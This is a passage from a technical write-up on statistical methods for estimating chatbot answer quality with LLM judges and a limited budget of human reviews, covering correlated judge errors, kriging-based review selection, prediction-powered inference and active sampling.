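This can happen because, at temperature 0, the judge always gives its more likely verdict. Suppose it would otherwise pass an answer 73% of the time with one wording and 27% with another. At temperature 0, it always passes the answer with the first wording and always fails it with the second. A team that can afford several calls should therefore vary the wording between them.

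### Reweighting or replacing judges

Better ways of combining votes might recover some of the lost independence. The Dawid–Skene method (1979) estimates each grader's error rates without human labels. It guesses the correct labels from the votes, calculates how often each grader disagrees with those guesses, uses these error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the results settle. But the method assumes that graders' errors are independent once the correct label is known. If several graders make the same mistakes, their votes reinforce one another, so the method can overestimate their accuracy and give them too much weight.

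In Kohli's main test, the Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of items, a plain majority vote on 72.0%, and a vote weighted by each judge's known accuracy on 72.2%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, neither Dawid–Skene nor the weighted vote closed more than 11% of this kind of gap. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges' errors, was unstable, raising accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on one dataset and lowering it from 88.7% to 86.2% on another.

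Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model the shared errors directly. They assume that the judges' scores depend on the hidden quality of an answer and on hidden confounders, such as its length, that affect many judges at once. One version of their method splits the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix into two parts:

Σ⁻¹ = S − L

S contains direct links between particular judges and has few non-zero entries. L describes the few hidden factors that influence many judges together. The method treats the strongest factor in L as quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it.

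Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small models as judges. It had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. At best, its error was 26.8% lower than a majority vote's, though on that dataset it was only 9% lower than a plain average's. On five of six classification and preference datasets, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method. But the choice of version mattered. On one dataset of human preferences, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, which was worse than a majority vote at 62.6%.

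The main risk is that the strongest factor the judges share may not be quality. If every judge responds more to length than to correctness, CARE may treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges that favor long answers most. When this is a concern, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor is quality. The chatbot team has a more basic problem, because two judges are too few to separate quality from a shared bias.

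Replacing some of the judges on a panel can add information that reweighting them can't. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. On all four datasets, the best swaps raised the variety of errors by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed judges ranked first to sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd. The strong judges had been making overlapping errors. However, the study chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of the accuracy gain may be luck.

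Judges from different developers can still make similar errors. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93. The team should therefore choose a replacement for judge B by comparing each candidate's errors with judge A's on human-reviewed answers.

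A weighted vote can't overturn a unanimous verdict, because every judge's weight supports the same label. The team needs another source of evidence to find unanimous verdicts that are wrong.

### A second review or a new answer

Human reviews are noisy too, so the team must decide when to get a second review of the same answer. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies this choice for comparing two classifiers, programs that assign one of two labels. Judges A and B are classifiers once the team converts their scores to pass or fail. As in the earlier comparison of two chatbot versions, the team can't learn which judge is better from answers on which they agree, so it should review only disputed answers when that is the goal.

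It should also review each answer only once. Suppose each reviewer matches the majority opinion with probability q. The better judge's expected lead in measured accuracy is then proportional to 2q − 1. If q is 0.8, a majority of three reviewers is right 89.6% of the time, which makes the expected lead 1.32 times as large. But with three reviews per answer, only a third as many answers can be reviewed, so the random error in the lead grows by a factor of about √3, or 1.73. Even with very noisy reviewers, a majority of three increases the expected lead by a factor of at most 1.5, which is too little to offset the larger error.

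Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is best for ranking classifiers when the budget is large enough. They also calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion smaller cases and found no counterexample. The proof requires each label to be right more than half the time, and the result can fail if label errors favour the worse classifier. They also make exceptions for when unlabelled items are expensive or when a precise accuracy figure matters more than the ranking. The first exception doesn't apply here, because the team already has 10,000 answers.

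Reviewing a new answer also tends to improve predictions of quality more than reviewing the same answer again. With the variances used earlier, 0.10 for an answer's quality and 0.06 for the noise in one review, the first review lowers the variance in quality to 0.0375 and the second to 0.023. The first review therefore reduces the variance by more than four times as much as the second, without counting the information it provides about neighbouring answers.

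A second human review is worthwhile when the team has to decide about one particular answer, such as an apparent safety failure that could delay a release. The team also needs some second reviews to measure how noisy human grades are. If two reviewers often disagree about the disputed answers, the team should check whether the rubric is ambiguous. If the rubric is clear, the team should report the disagreement instead of adding a tie-breaking vote.

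### Reserving reviews for unanimous verdicts

If the team used all 200 reviews on disputed answers, it could learn a lot about which judge to trust, but it would find none of the 450 errors that A and B share in the example with correlated errors. The team would do better to reserve a fixed share of the reviews for a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree.

For example, the team could review 80 of the 8,900 agreed answers and 100 of the 1,100 disputed ones, and use the last 20 reviews for second opinions. These would go first to agreed answers on which the reviewer contradicted both judges, because some of those contradictions will be the reviewer's mistakes. Any left over would go to randomly chosen disputed answers. Rechecking the contradictions removes false alarms but can't find shared errors that the first reviewer missed.

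With a correlation of 0.391, about 5% of the agreed verdicts are wrong, so the 80 reviews should find about four shared errors. Independent judges would produce four or more only about 2% of the time, so finding four would be good evidence that the judges' errors are correlated. The total would remain uncertain, because four errors in 80 are compatible with an error rate between 1.4% and 12.3%, or about 120 to 1,100 answers. Even if the reviews found no errors, as many as 330 of the agreed verdicts could still be wrong.

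To find failures that both judges missed, the team should draw all 80 agreed answers from those that both judges passed. To estimate the pool average, it should include both agreed passes and agreed fails, and count each agreed review as about 111 answers and each disputed review as 11. Without these weights, the disputed answers would provide more than half of the evidence, though they make up only 11% of the pool. If the average is the only target, the team should review more than 80 agreed answers, because they make up most of the pool and their error rate is so uncertain.

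## Choosing which output to review next

After deciding how many answers people should review from each group, such as 80 agreed and 100 disputed, the team still has to choose which ones. It can draw them at random. If its measure of distance between answers has passed the variogram check, it can instead calculate how much each possible review would contribute and pick the best one, which will depend on the target.

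### What one more review is worth

Let k(i, j) be the covariance, given the reviews so far, between the qualities of answers i and j. The prediction variance of answer i is vᵢ = k(i, i). Let τ² be the noise variance of a review and M the number of answers in the pool. Reviewing answer i lowers the prediction variance of answer j by k(i, j)² / (vᵢ + τ²).

The simplest rule picks the answer with the highest vᵢ, which ignores the rest of the pool. A team that wants a map of the whole pool should instead look for the largest fall in the average variance:

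(1/M) Σⱼ k(i, j)² / (vᵢ + τ²)

If the target is the pool average, the relevant quantity is the fall in the variance of that average:

[(1/M) Σⱼ k(i, j)]² / (vᵢ + τ²)

The first formula squares the covariances before adding them, while the second adds them before squaring, so positive and negative covariances, both of which score histories can produce, can cancel. A question that is positively related to half of the others and negatively related to the rest can therefore improve every prediction but do almost nothing to improve the estimate of the average.

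Mutual information measures the expected fall in entropy, which for a Gaussian quantity is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. *Approximate Computational Approaches for Bayesian Sensor Placement in High Dimensions* (2017) credits the idea of judging experiments this way to Lindley in 1956. The result depends on whether the team counts information about the reviewed answer itself:

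information about the whole pool = ½ ln(1 + vᵢ/τ²)

information about the other answers = ½ ln[(vᵢ + τ²) / (uᵢ + τ²)]

Here uᵢ is the variance that answer i would still have if the team knew the exact quality of every other answer.

To find failures, the team can pick the answer most likely to fall below a quality threshold c. If μᵢ is the predicted quality and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

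chance of failure = Φ((c − μᵢ) / √vᵢ)

If the team wants to sort answers into failures and non-failures, it should prioritise answers whose chance of failure is near 50%, because it is least sure how to classify those.

### The most uncertain answer

In an example pool of ten answers, one is a poem about tax law, unlike any of the others, and nine are similar answers about drug doses. The poem has a prediction variance of 1 and no covariance with the rest. Each dose answer has a variance of 0.8 and a covariance of 0.6 with each of the other dose answers. The review noise is 0.25. The predicted quality is 0.5 for the poem and −0.3 for each dose answer, and an answer fails if its quality is below −1.

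| Measure | Poem | One dose answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction variance | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Fall in the average variance | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Fall in the variance of the pool average | 0.008 | 0.299 |
| Information about the whole pool | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Information about the other answers | 0 | 0.40 |
| Chance of failure | 7% | 22% |

The poem is the most uncertain answer, but reviewing it reveals nothing about the other nine. Reviewing a dose answer lowers the variance of the pool average from 0.514 to 0.215, while reviewing the poem lowers it only to 0.506.

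Choosing the review that gives the most information about the whole pool also selects the poem. When noise is equal across answers, this criterion always ranks them in the same order as prediction variance. *Stochastic stiffness identification and response estimation of Timoshenko beams* (2023), which places sensors along a beam, derives the same rule by minimizing the entropy of the unmeasured locations. If measurements are exact, the total entropy is the entropy of the measured locations plus whatever remains elsewhere, so measuring the most uncertain location leaves the least. In the example, reviewing the poem counts as progress because the poem is no longer unknown, even though the dose answers are as uncertain as before.

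*Environmental Sensor Placement with Convolutional Gaussian Neural Processes* (2022) also describes a version that uses each location's variance and ignores covariances. Here, this version calculates the fall in entropy separately for each answer and adds the results, which gives 0.80 for the poem and 2.96 for a dose answer.

Under the average-variance rule, the first two reviews go to dose answers. The third goes to the poem, because reviewing it would lower the average variance by 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a third dose answer. In a pool of 10,000, though, an isolated answer could wait a very long time for review. If the team is worried about rare but dangerous answers, it should set aside some reviews for isolated ones, because no other answer in the pool provides evidence about them.

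The chance of failure is the only measure in the table that depends on the grades. If the first dose answer gets a grade of −1.5, the chance of failure for each of the other eight rises from 22% to 49%. If it gets +1.5, the chance falls below 1%, and the poem becomes the better candidate.

### Greedy choices and batches

The 200 answers that look best to review individually may not form the best set of 200, but there are far too many possible sets to compare. The usual approximation is greedy, meaning the team picks the best answer to review, updates the covariances as if people had reviewed it, and then picks the next.

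The update prevents redundant choices. Suppose two near-duplicates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and an unrelated answer has a variance of 0.9. Without the update, the team would pick both near-duplicates first because they have the highest variances. With the update, picking one lowers the other's variance to 0.28, so the team picks the unrelated answer next. The team can make these updates before it has any grades, as long as the covariance parameters are fixed.

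A rule that uses grades to choose the next output can be applied only after some outputs have been graded. *Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys* (2015) describes a general procedure for sampling this way. Researchers measure an initial sample chosen without adaptation, fit the model, and then add locations in batches, refitting after each one. A batch size of one is best in theory, but in the paper's disease survey it would have meant repeated trips to remote villages. For the chatbot team, the main drawback of small batches is that reviewers have to wait for one another.

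### Where to put cheap air sensors

Yoo and colleagues adapted this procedure to choose sites for cheap air sensors, using fixed rank kriging to combine them with official stations and a coarse atmospheric model. The value of a site s is:

U(s) = √(prediction variance at s) + λT(s)

T(s) is a risk term, such as 1 near a major road and 0 elsewhere, and λ is its weight. The method chooses a batch of sites with high values, collects or simulates their measurements, updates the uncertainty map, and then chooses the next batch.

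Within a batch, the uncertainty map stays the same, so the highest values could all lie in one small area. The method therefore requires a minimum distance between new sites. The paper's formula reverses the inequality, which would force the sites together, but the text describes the intended rule.

Yoo and colleagues first tested the method on simulated pollution in a square with sides of length 1. The pollution had a variance of 1 and an exponential covariance with a length-scale of 0.3. Fifty accurate stations stood in five clusters, and a 10 by 10 grid supplied noisy area averages. They added 10, 30, 50 or 70 cheap sensors, with signal-to-noise ratios from 1 to 9. This ratio is the variance of the pollution divided by the variance of the measurement error. The accurate stations had a ratio of 9 and the coarse grid a ratio of 1.

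For each combination, the study compared adaptive with random placement over 100 simulated fields, with 30 draws of sensor noise per field. Placement made essentially no difference with 10 sensors at any noise level, but adaptive placement clearly reduced prediction error with 70. This advantage grew sharply as the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1 to 3, but little beyond that.

In a separate comparison of batch sizes, Yoo and colleagues selected the sites 10%, 50% or 100% at a time. The smallest batches gave the lowest average prediction variance for every number of sensors.

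The method also tended to put sensors at the border of the square. Border sites are uncertain because they have neighbours on only one side, but for the same reason a sensor there provides information about less of the map. This is a milder form of the problem with the poem. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work on modified rules that avoid it, and expect a risk term to remove it in most cases.

Their second test used two counties in western New York, Erie and Niagara. They generated a realistic pollution field from an atmospheric model's output for one day in 2011, then simulated readings from the seven existing stations and from 51 grid cells, each 12 km across. The stations stood close together in a polluted area, so their readings averaged 7.16, against a true regional average of 5.37. The grid covered the whole region and averaged 5.42.

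The method then placed 20 cheap sensors, one at a time and at least 3 km apart. The risk term was 1 for sites that were within 2 km of a major highway and in a postal area with an unusually high share of people aged 75 or over. Yoo and colleagues set its weight to 1 so that sensors were very unlikely to go anywhere else. In effect, the method ranked the high-risk sites by uncertainty.

The new sensors greatly reduced the stated uncertainty near them but changed the predicted map only slightly, probably because the pollution varied smoothly. Over 100 simulations of sensor noise, the typical size of the errors fell considerably, but the average signed error sometimes got worse. The test only compared results with and without the new sensors, so it provides no evidence that the placement rule works better than choosing sites at random.

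### From sensors to human reviews

Yoo and colleagues had accurate stations in fixed places and looked for places to put cheap, noisy sensors. The chatbot team has the opposite problem, because it already has automated scores for every answer and has to choose which answers to send for accurate human review.

The formulas still apply because they depend only on how noisy each source is and what it measures. The warning about redundant batches also applies. If the team doesn't update the covariances between choices, it can set a minimum distance or allow only one answer per conversation in each batch. It should make an exception for the close pairs it needs to estimate the nugget.

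A single pass-or-fail review is unbiased but noisy, so the results on noise are less encouraging for human review than they look. With a quality variance of 0.10 and a noise variance of 0.06, its signal-to-noise ratio is only 1.7, near the low end of the range that Yoo and colleagues tested, where careful placement gained least. Averaging two reviews of each answer would raise the ratio to 3.3 but halve the number of answers reviewed. Yoo and colleagues kept the number of sensors fixed when they varied sensor quality, so their results don't account for this loss.

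It is also unclear whether 200 reviews are more like 10 sensors or 70. A square with a length-scale of 0.3 contains roughly 11 patches of similar pollution, so 70 sensors are about six per patch. A varied pool of chatbot answers could easily contain hundreds of patches of similar answers, leaving fewer than one review per patch. In that case we should expect little benefit from choosing carefully which answers to review.

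The biggest difference is that the simulations assumed every source was unbiased and had known noise. If the team assumes the same about judges A and B, the judges' scores already lower the prediction variance to about 0.024 for every answer. Because the variance is then almost the same across the pool, the rules give little reason to review one answer before another. They also assign no value to discovering that a judge is wrong, because the model includes no judge error other than random noise.

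The team can avoid this by applying kriging to the gaps between human grades and judge A's scores. These gaps are known only for reviewed answers, so the prediction variance is high for answers unlike any that people have reviewed. The rules then select answers from parts of the pool where nobody has checked the judge.

### Choosing a set to test a judge

When the goal is to estimate a judge's reliability, the value of each review depends on which other answers are reviewed, because reliability is measured as a correlation across the whole set. Metric Match, from Unell and colleagues, therefore chooses whole sets of answers. Suppose judge A's scores have a correlation of 0.60 with judge B's over the full pool, and 0.45, 0.58 and 0.75 on three random sets. The method sends the second set to human reviewers because its correlation is closest to 0.60, then reports A's correlation with the human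 grades on that set.

With several other judges, the method averages A's agreement with each of them. Unell and colleagues tested each of five LLMs as the judge, comparing it with the other four. With 15 sets of human ratings, this made 75 test cases, each with 300 outputs. They varied the number of reviews from 5 to 50, used four measures of agreement, and repeated each test 40 times.

On average, the method saved 32.5% of the human ratings. In a medical example, it needed 25 ratings instead of 50, which would save $1,041.67 if each rating took five minutes and raters were paid $500 an hour. The average error fell by 26.7% for the intraclass correlation but by only 9.1% for Krippendorff's alpha, both of which measure agreement between raters.

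A single team may see a less consistent benefit than these averages suggest. Metric Match had a lower error than random selection in 83.8% of comparisons when errors were averaged over the 40 repetitions, but in only 53.8% of comparisons within single repetitions. With 5 reviews, it had the lower error in 57% to 64% of single repetitions, depending on the measure, but with 50 reviews this fell to 47% to 53%. Its average error with 50 reviews was still lower in most cases, which suggests that it helps mainly by avoiding unusually bad sets of outputs. The experiments didn't test 200 reviews.

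*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues), also shows why the average matters more than the best result. It proposed seven sampling methods and reported a relative improvement of up to 41% in the precision of the intraclass correlation.

Where Metric Match did worse than random selection, Unell and colleagues found evidence that agreement between judges had poorly predicted the judge's agreement with people. Shared errors could be one cause. If A and B overlook the same wrong doses, they agree on those answers, so a set can match the pool's correlation between judges while containing far too many or too few answers with doses that both judges missed.

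### When adaptive choice magnifies a wrong model

Adaptive rules can save a lot of effort when cases differ in how much data they need. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that can pass a test prompt on one run and fail it on the next. The budget covers repeated runs rather than human reviews, and the goal is to estimate how many prompts the system passes with a probability above some threshold. In a single run on 27 web-search questions, the system passed 17, but the most likely number with a pass rate above 90% was only 6.

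For each prompt, let γ be the current probability that the pass rate is below the threshold. If the prompts are independent, the variance of the count is the sum of γ(1 − γ) over all prompts. The value of another run is therefore:

γ(1 − γ) − [θγ₁(1 − γ₁) + (1 − θ)γ₀(1 − γ₀)]

Here θ is the estimated pass rate, and γ₁ and γ₀ are the values γ would take after a pass or a failure. Suppose the threshold is 50% and every pass rate is equally likely at the start. The first run of a prompt lowers the variance by 0.0625 on average. After one pass and one failure, the next run lowers it by an average of 0.035. After five passes and no failures, the average reduction is only 0.0004, so the method runs other prompts instead.

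Kher and colleagues compared this greedy rule with running all prompts equally often. At the thresholds in their main experiments, the rule reached the same accuracy with 40% fewer runs on the web-search questions, 47% fewer on simulated household tasks and 48% fewer on comparisons of two chatbots. It saved no runs on a set of 100 harmful requests with a threshold of 95%. The model refused nearly all of them almost every time, so most prompts needed many runs to confirm that they were above the threshold. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the rule needed 54% to 84% fewer runs on the same requests.

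These figures measure how quickly the method approaches the estimate it would make from all the stored runs, which may differ from the true value. After an average of ten runs per web-search question, equal allocation's error relative to that estimate was 3.4 times the greedy rule's. The ratio was only 1.1 when error was measured against a simple count of the questions whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold. That count is noisy because it is based on 20 runs per question.

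The rule can also compare two systems by adding the value of a run for each and running both on the same prompt. In a simulation with 50 prompts and a budget of half a run per prompt for each system, this picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal allocation.

A further experiment shows how adaptive choice can go wrong. Two LLM judges scored 100 responses from 1 to 5, and the goal was to estimate how many responses a judge would give a 5 more than 75% of the time. Kher and colleagues simulated the judge calls using each judge's known score probabilities, so they could check the estimates against the true count.

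One of their models assumes that each score comes from a hidden value with bell-shaped noise. That assumption didn't fit the judge Gemma-4-31B, which gave some responses mostly very high or very low scores, with few in between. Suppose a judge gives a response a 5 on 80% of calls and a 1 on the rest. The response belongs in the count, but the model can fit the 1s only by lowering its estimate of the hidden value, so it underestimates the chance of a 5. More calls can then increase the probability the model assigns to the response not belonging.

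The adaptive rules concentrated their calls on these responses. The model's 90% intervals contained the true count in only 13% to 23% of runs. A second model treated the five scores as separate categories, so it didn't assume a bell shape. Its intervals contained the true count in 98% to 100% of runs under adaptive selection. The low coverage therefore came from combining a wrong model with a rule that selected the cases that model described worst.

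Kriging can fail in the opposite way, by steering reviews away from the cases it describes worst. If the distance measure puts the 4 g and 14 g paracetamol answers very close together, reviewing the first lowers the stated variance of the second. A rule that picks high-variance outputs will then pass over the dangerous 14 g answer, so the team never collects the grade that would expose the mistake. This is consistent with ProEval's results with raw embeddings, where choosing questions to reduce the variance was worse on average than choosing at random. Reviewing some outputs at random gives the team a chance to notice the mistake, because the model doesn't affect which outputs are chosen.

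### Covariances estimated from selected reviews

Selective reviews can distort the model's parameters even if its form is right. In the earlier example, failures made up 20% of the pool but half of the reviews, so the variance of the grades was too high. If the team finds failures so well that they make up 95% of the reviews, the variance is instead too low, at 0.0475, and the model will treat the pool as much more uniform than it is.

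The correction in *Correcting spatial Gaussian process parameter and prediction variance estimation under informative sampling* gives each pair of measurements a weight based on how likely the sample was to include them. If pᵢ and pⱼ are the selection probabilities of two answers and the selections are independent, the weight is:

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (pᵢpⱼ)

Suppose failures are four times as likely as passes to reach a reviewer, and so make up half of the reviews. Half of the pairs of unrelated answers then have different grades. With the weights, a pair of failures counts one sixteenth as much as a pair of passes, and a mixed pair counts one quarter as much. The weighted share of pairs with different grades is 32%, and half of that is the correct variance, 0.16.

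The paper tested this on simulated populations of about 4,350 locations, with three sampling designs for each. The weights reduced the bias in the covariance parameters under every design. They made little difference to the accuracy of the predictions, so they mainly improved the stated uncertainty. Weighting locations by how densely the sample covered their area, instead of by their selection probabilities, sometimes made the bias worse.

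The effect was modest in a test with real data on nitrate in about 7,000 Californian wells. The sample included 40% of the wells in areas that had few, but only 10% in areas that had the most. Without weights, the estimated range parameter was 10.5% below the value from all the wells. With weights, it was 5.5% above, the same as for a simple random sample of similar size. These figures come from one sample of each kind, so they don't show how much the correction usually helps.

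The weights can also make the estimates unstable. If each answer in one pair had a 1% chance of being selected and each answer in another had a 50% chance, the first pair would count 2,500 times as much as the second. A few unusual pairs could then determine the whole variogram, especially with only 200 reviews.

A purely greedy plan has a more basic problem. It picks one answer with certainty and gives the others no chance, so the team has no useful selection probabilities to put into the formula. The team can still use the correction if it converts each answer's value into a selection probability, sets a minimum probability for every answer, and records these probabilities before the draw.

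## Correcting automated scores with a random human sample

Kriging's stated uncertainty is only as trustworthy as its model, but a team that records selection probabilities can estimate the pool average without modeling how grades vary between answers. This second approach, called design-based, treats the pool as fixed, so all the randomness comes from which outputs end up in the sample, as Skalnes and Oberst explain in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026). The team sets the selection probabilities, so it knows them exactly. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the judges are badly biased and the distance measure is useless.

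This guarantee covers averages over the pool or over large groups, but not individual answers that nobody reviewed. A team that wants to know where failures occur therefore still needs a model to predict them.

### Why hard cases need weights

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 answers are hard to grade, and people accept half of them. People accept 83.3% of the other 9,000, so the acceptance rate for the whole pool is 80%. If the team reviews 200 hard answers and averages the grades, it gets about 50%. Reviewing more hard answers makes the team more certain of that wrong figure. If it reviews 100 answers from each group, the plain average is about 67%, still well below 80%.

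To correct this, the team counts each reviewed answer as one over its selection probability. With 100 reviews in each group, a hard answer has a 1 in 10 chance of selection and counts as 10 answers. An easy answer has a 1 in 90 chance and counts as 90. The weighted average is (50 × 10 + 83.3 × 90) / 10,000, or 80%. In general:

estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the size of the pool, yᵢ is the grade answer i would get, πᵢ is its selection probability, and sᵢ is 1 if a person reviews it and 0 otherwise. On average sᵢ equals πᵢ, so the two cancel and the estimate is unbiased. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It requires every πᵢ to be above zero, so a team that reviews only hard answers can't correct its estimate this way.

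The same bias arises when developers train a model on deliberately difficult examples. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that these examples make the model's errors look too large, but overfitting makes them look too small, which can partly offset the bias. This offset doesn't occur when evaluating a finished chatbot.

Weighting alone can leave the estimate noisy. If the team flips a separate coin for each answer, with a 2% chance of review, the number of reviews has a standard deviation of 14. The weighted estimate varies with that number, so its standard error is 6.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a random sample of exactly 200. Skalnes and Oberst recommend an old survey method that keeps unequal probabilities but fixes the sample size. In the simplest version, the team adjusts the coins so that each answer keeps its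 intended probability of review, then repeats the full set of flips until it selects exactly 200 answers. They prove that in large samples this method is never worse than separate coin flips. In their experiments, it helped most when the automated predictions were poorly calibrated.

### Prediction-powered inference

Automated scores reduce the noise further, because they leave less for the reviews to estimate. Let an answer's gap be its human grade minus its automated score. For any judge:

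average human grade = average score + average gap

The team knows the average score exactly, because the judge has scored the whole pool. It only has to estimate the average gap. With a random sample of n answers, each equally likely to be drawn, the estimate is:

estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the judge's score for answer i. The first sum runs over the pool and the second over the reviewed answers. If judge A's scores average 86% and the human grades in the sample average six points below A's scores for the same answers, the estimate is 80%. This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), a name taken from a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and others. Skalnes and Oberst trace the idea to survey statisticians in 1976. *AutoEval Done Right* applied PPI to evaluating AI models, including chatbots that people compare in pairs.

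The variance of the estimate is the variance of the gaps divided by n, apart from a small correction for the finite pool. A constant bias doesn't increase this variance. In the earlier example, judge A's noise and the reviewer's noise gave the gaps a variance of 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the grades themselves. With 200 reviews, PPI therefore lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.2 points.

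With a poor judge, the gaps can vary more than the grades, and PPI then does worse than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the scores by a factor λ:

estimate = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ + λ [(1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ fⱼ]

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. For a large pool, the best value and the resulting variance are:

λ = Cov(y, f) / Var(f)

variance = (1 − ρ²) Var(y) / n

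where ρ is the correlation between the human grades and the scores. For judge A, λ is 0.10/0.14 = 0.71, which is the slope of the calibration line in the section on data fusion. The standard error falls to 2.1 points, and the 200 reviews are worth about 360 without a judge. In practice the team has to estimate λ from the reviews, which adds a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

PPI++ applies the same weight λ to predictions across the whole pool, which can waste information. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the predictions rise with the true values in one half of the data and fall in the other. The overall correlation is zero, so PPI++ ignores the predictions. Using them only in the first half would reduce the variance by up to 16%. A judge that scores short answers accurately but favors wordy mistakes in long ones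 could cause the same problem.

### Choosing the selection probabilities

The team can combine the correction with unequal probabilities by weighting the gaps instead of the grades:

estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ [fᵢ + sᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ]

Zrnic and Candès (2024) use this estimator in *Active Statistical Inference* and choose the probabilities to make its variance as small as possible. With equal probabilities it reduces to PPI. It is unbiased however poor the scores are. If eᵢ is the expected size of the gap for answer i (strictly, the square root of the expected squared gap), and the team selects answers independently, the variance for a fixed pool is:

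variance = (1/N²) Σᵢ eᵢ² (1/πᵢ − 1)

The probabilities have to add up to the number of reviews, so raising one means lowering another. A small increase in πᵢ reduces the sum at a rate of eᵢ²/πᵢ². If this rate is higher for one answer than for another, the team can reduce the variance by moving some probability to the first answer. No such move helps once the rates are equal, which means that eᵢ/πᵢ is the same for every answer. The best probabilities are therefore proportional to the expected size of the judge's error:

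πᵢ = n eᵢ / Σⱼ eⱼ

For example, suppose a judge more accurate than A has gaps of typical size 0.1 on the 9,000 easy answers and 0.5 on the 1,000 hard ones. With pass-or-fail reviews, we would expect a typical gap of 0.5 when the judge scores an answer 0.5 and half of reviewers would accept it, and a gap of 0.1 when the judge scores an answer about 0.99 and 99% of reviewers would accept it. The table compares three ways to allocate an expected 200 reviews. Its last column gives the number of equal-chance reviews needed for the same precision.

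| Selection | Easy answers reviewed | Hard answers reviewed | Standard error | Equivalent reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 180 | 20 | 0.0129 | 200 |
| Proportional to error size | 129 | 71 | 0.0097 | 347 |
| Proportional to reversed scores | 196 | 4 | 0.0248 | 55 |

Even the best plan assigns most reviews to easy answers, because there are nine times as many easy answers as hard ones. Moving about 50 reviews to the hard answers cuts the standard error by a quarter.

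Nobody knows the error sizes in advance, so Zrnic and Candès estimate them. If the labels are pass or fail and the model gives a probability p of a pass, their estimate is 2 min(p, 1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. For numerical labels, they train a second model on past data to predict the size of the first model's errors.

One test used a Pew survey about the 2020 US presidential election, where a model predicted from people's backgrounds whether they approved of each candidate's messaging. For Joe Biden, the method needed over 85% fewer responses than a plain random sample for an equally narrow confidence interval, but only about 25% fewer than PPI with equal chances of selection. If a plain sample needed 100 responses, PPI would need roughly 20 and active selection 15, so most of the saving came from the predictions. Active selection helped more in an analysis of age and income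 in census data, where it needed over 60% fewer responses than PPI.

### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

The third row of the table shows the result when the judge is most confident where it is least accurate. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is nearly twice what it would be if every answer had an equal chance of review, and close to the 0.028 of a sample that ignores the judge. On average, only four hard answers reach a reviewer, and each is weighted as 230 answers. A gap of 0.5 between the judge's and the reviewer's scores on one of them therefore moves the estimate for the whole pool by more than a percentage point.

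Disagreement between judges can be a similarly misleading score when the judges share errors. In the earlier example, judges A and B disagreed on 1,100 answers and agreed on 8,900, but both were wrong on 450 of the agreed answers. A was also wrong on 550 of the disputed ones. If the team corrects A's verdicts, the typical gap is therefore 0.71 for disputed answers and 0.22 for agreed ones. The best plan is to send 56 reviews to disputed answers and 144 to agreed ones, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. Giving every answer an equal chance of review raises it to 2.2 points. If the team instead trusts agreement and expects to send 195 reviews to disputed answers and 5 to agreed ones, the standard error is 9 points, about three times what it would be without any judge.

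Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the active rule with one that gives every answer the same chance of review. In the example, an equal mixture of the two rules gives each answer at least a 1% chance of review, so none can count as more than 100 answers. With accurate uncertainty scores, the mixture has a standard error of 0.0102, slightly above the optimal 0.0097. With reversed scores, its standard error is 0.0157, compared with 0.0248 for the active rule alone.

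Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture from data. Let ρ now be the weight on equal chances, running from 0 (fully active) to 1 (fully equal). They compare several ways of moving between the extremes, including these two:

linear: π = (1 − ρ) π_active + ρ π_equal

geometric: π ∝ π_active^(1−ρ) × π_equal^ρ

The method scales the geometric version to keep the expected number of reviews the same. It estimates the variance for each ρ from the predicted error sizes and picks the ρ with the lowest estimate.

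That step is circular if the team used the same error predictions to set the active probabilities, because the rule built on those predictions will always look best when judged by them. The method therefore allows for any pattern of mistakes in the predictions, up to a certain total size, and picks the ρ with the lowest worst-case variance. A larger allowance moves the sampling probabilities closer to equal. Cross-validation sets the size of the allowance by repeatedly testing the predictions on data left out of the fit.

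On the Pew survey, active selection did worse than selecting items with equal chances when there was little data for learning the error sizes, and better when there was more. The robust method was never worse than either, and the geometric mixture worked best on the survey data. Li and colleagues also tried three tasks in which GPT-4o labelled texts and stated its confidence: the political leaning of news articles, the politeness of online requests, and misinformation in headlines. Selecting texts by GPT-4o's stated uncertainty often gave wide intervals, because the model was overconfident and some texts had very small chances of selection. The robust method was essentially never worse than the other methods on these tasks, and sometimes much better.

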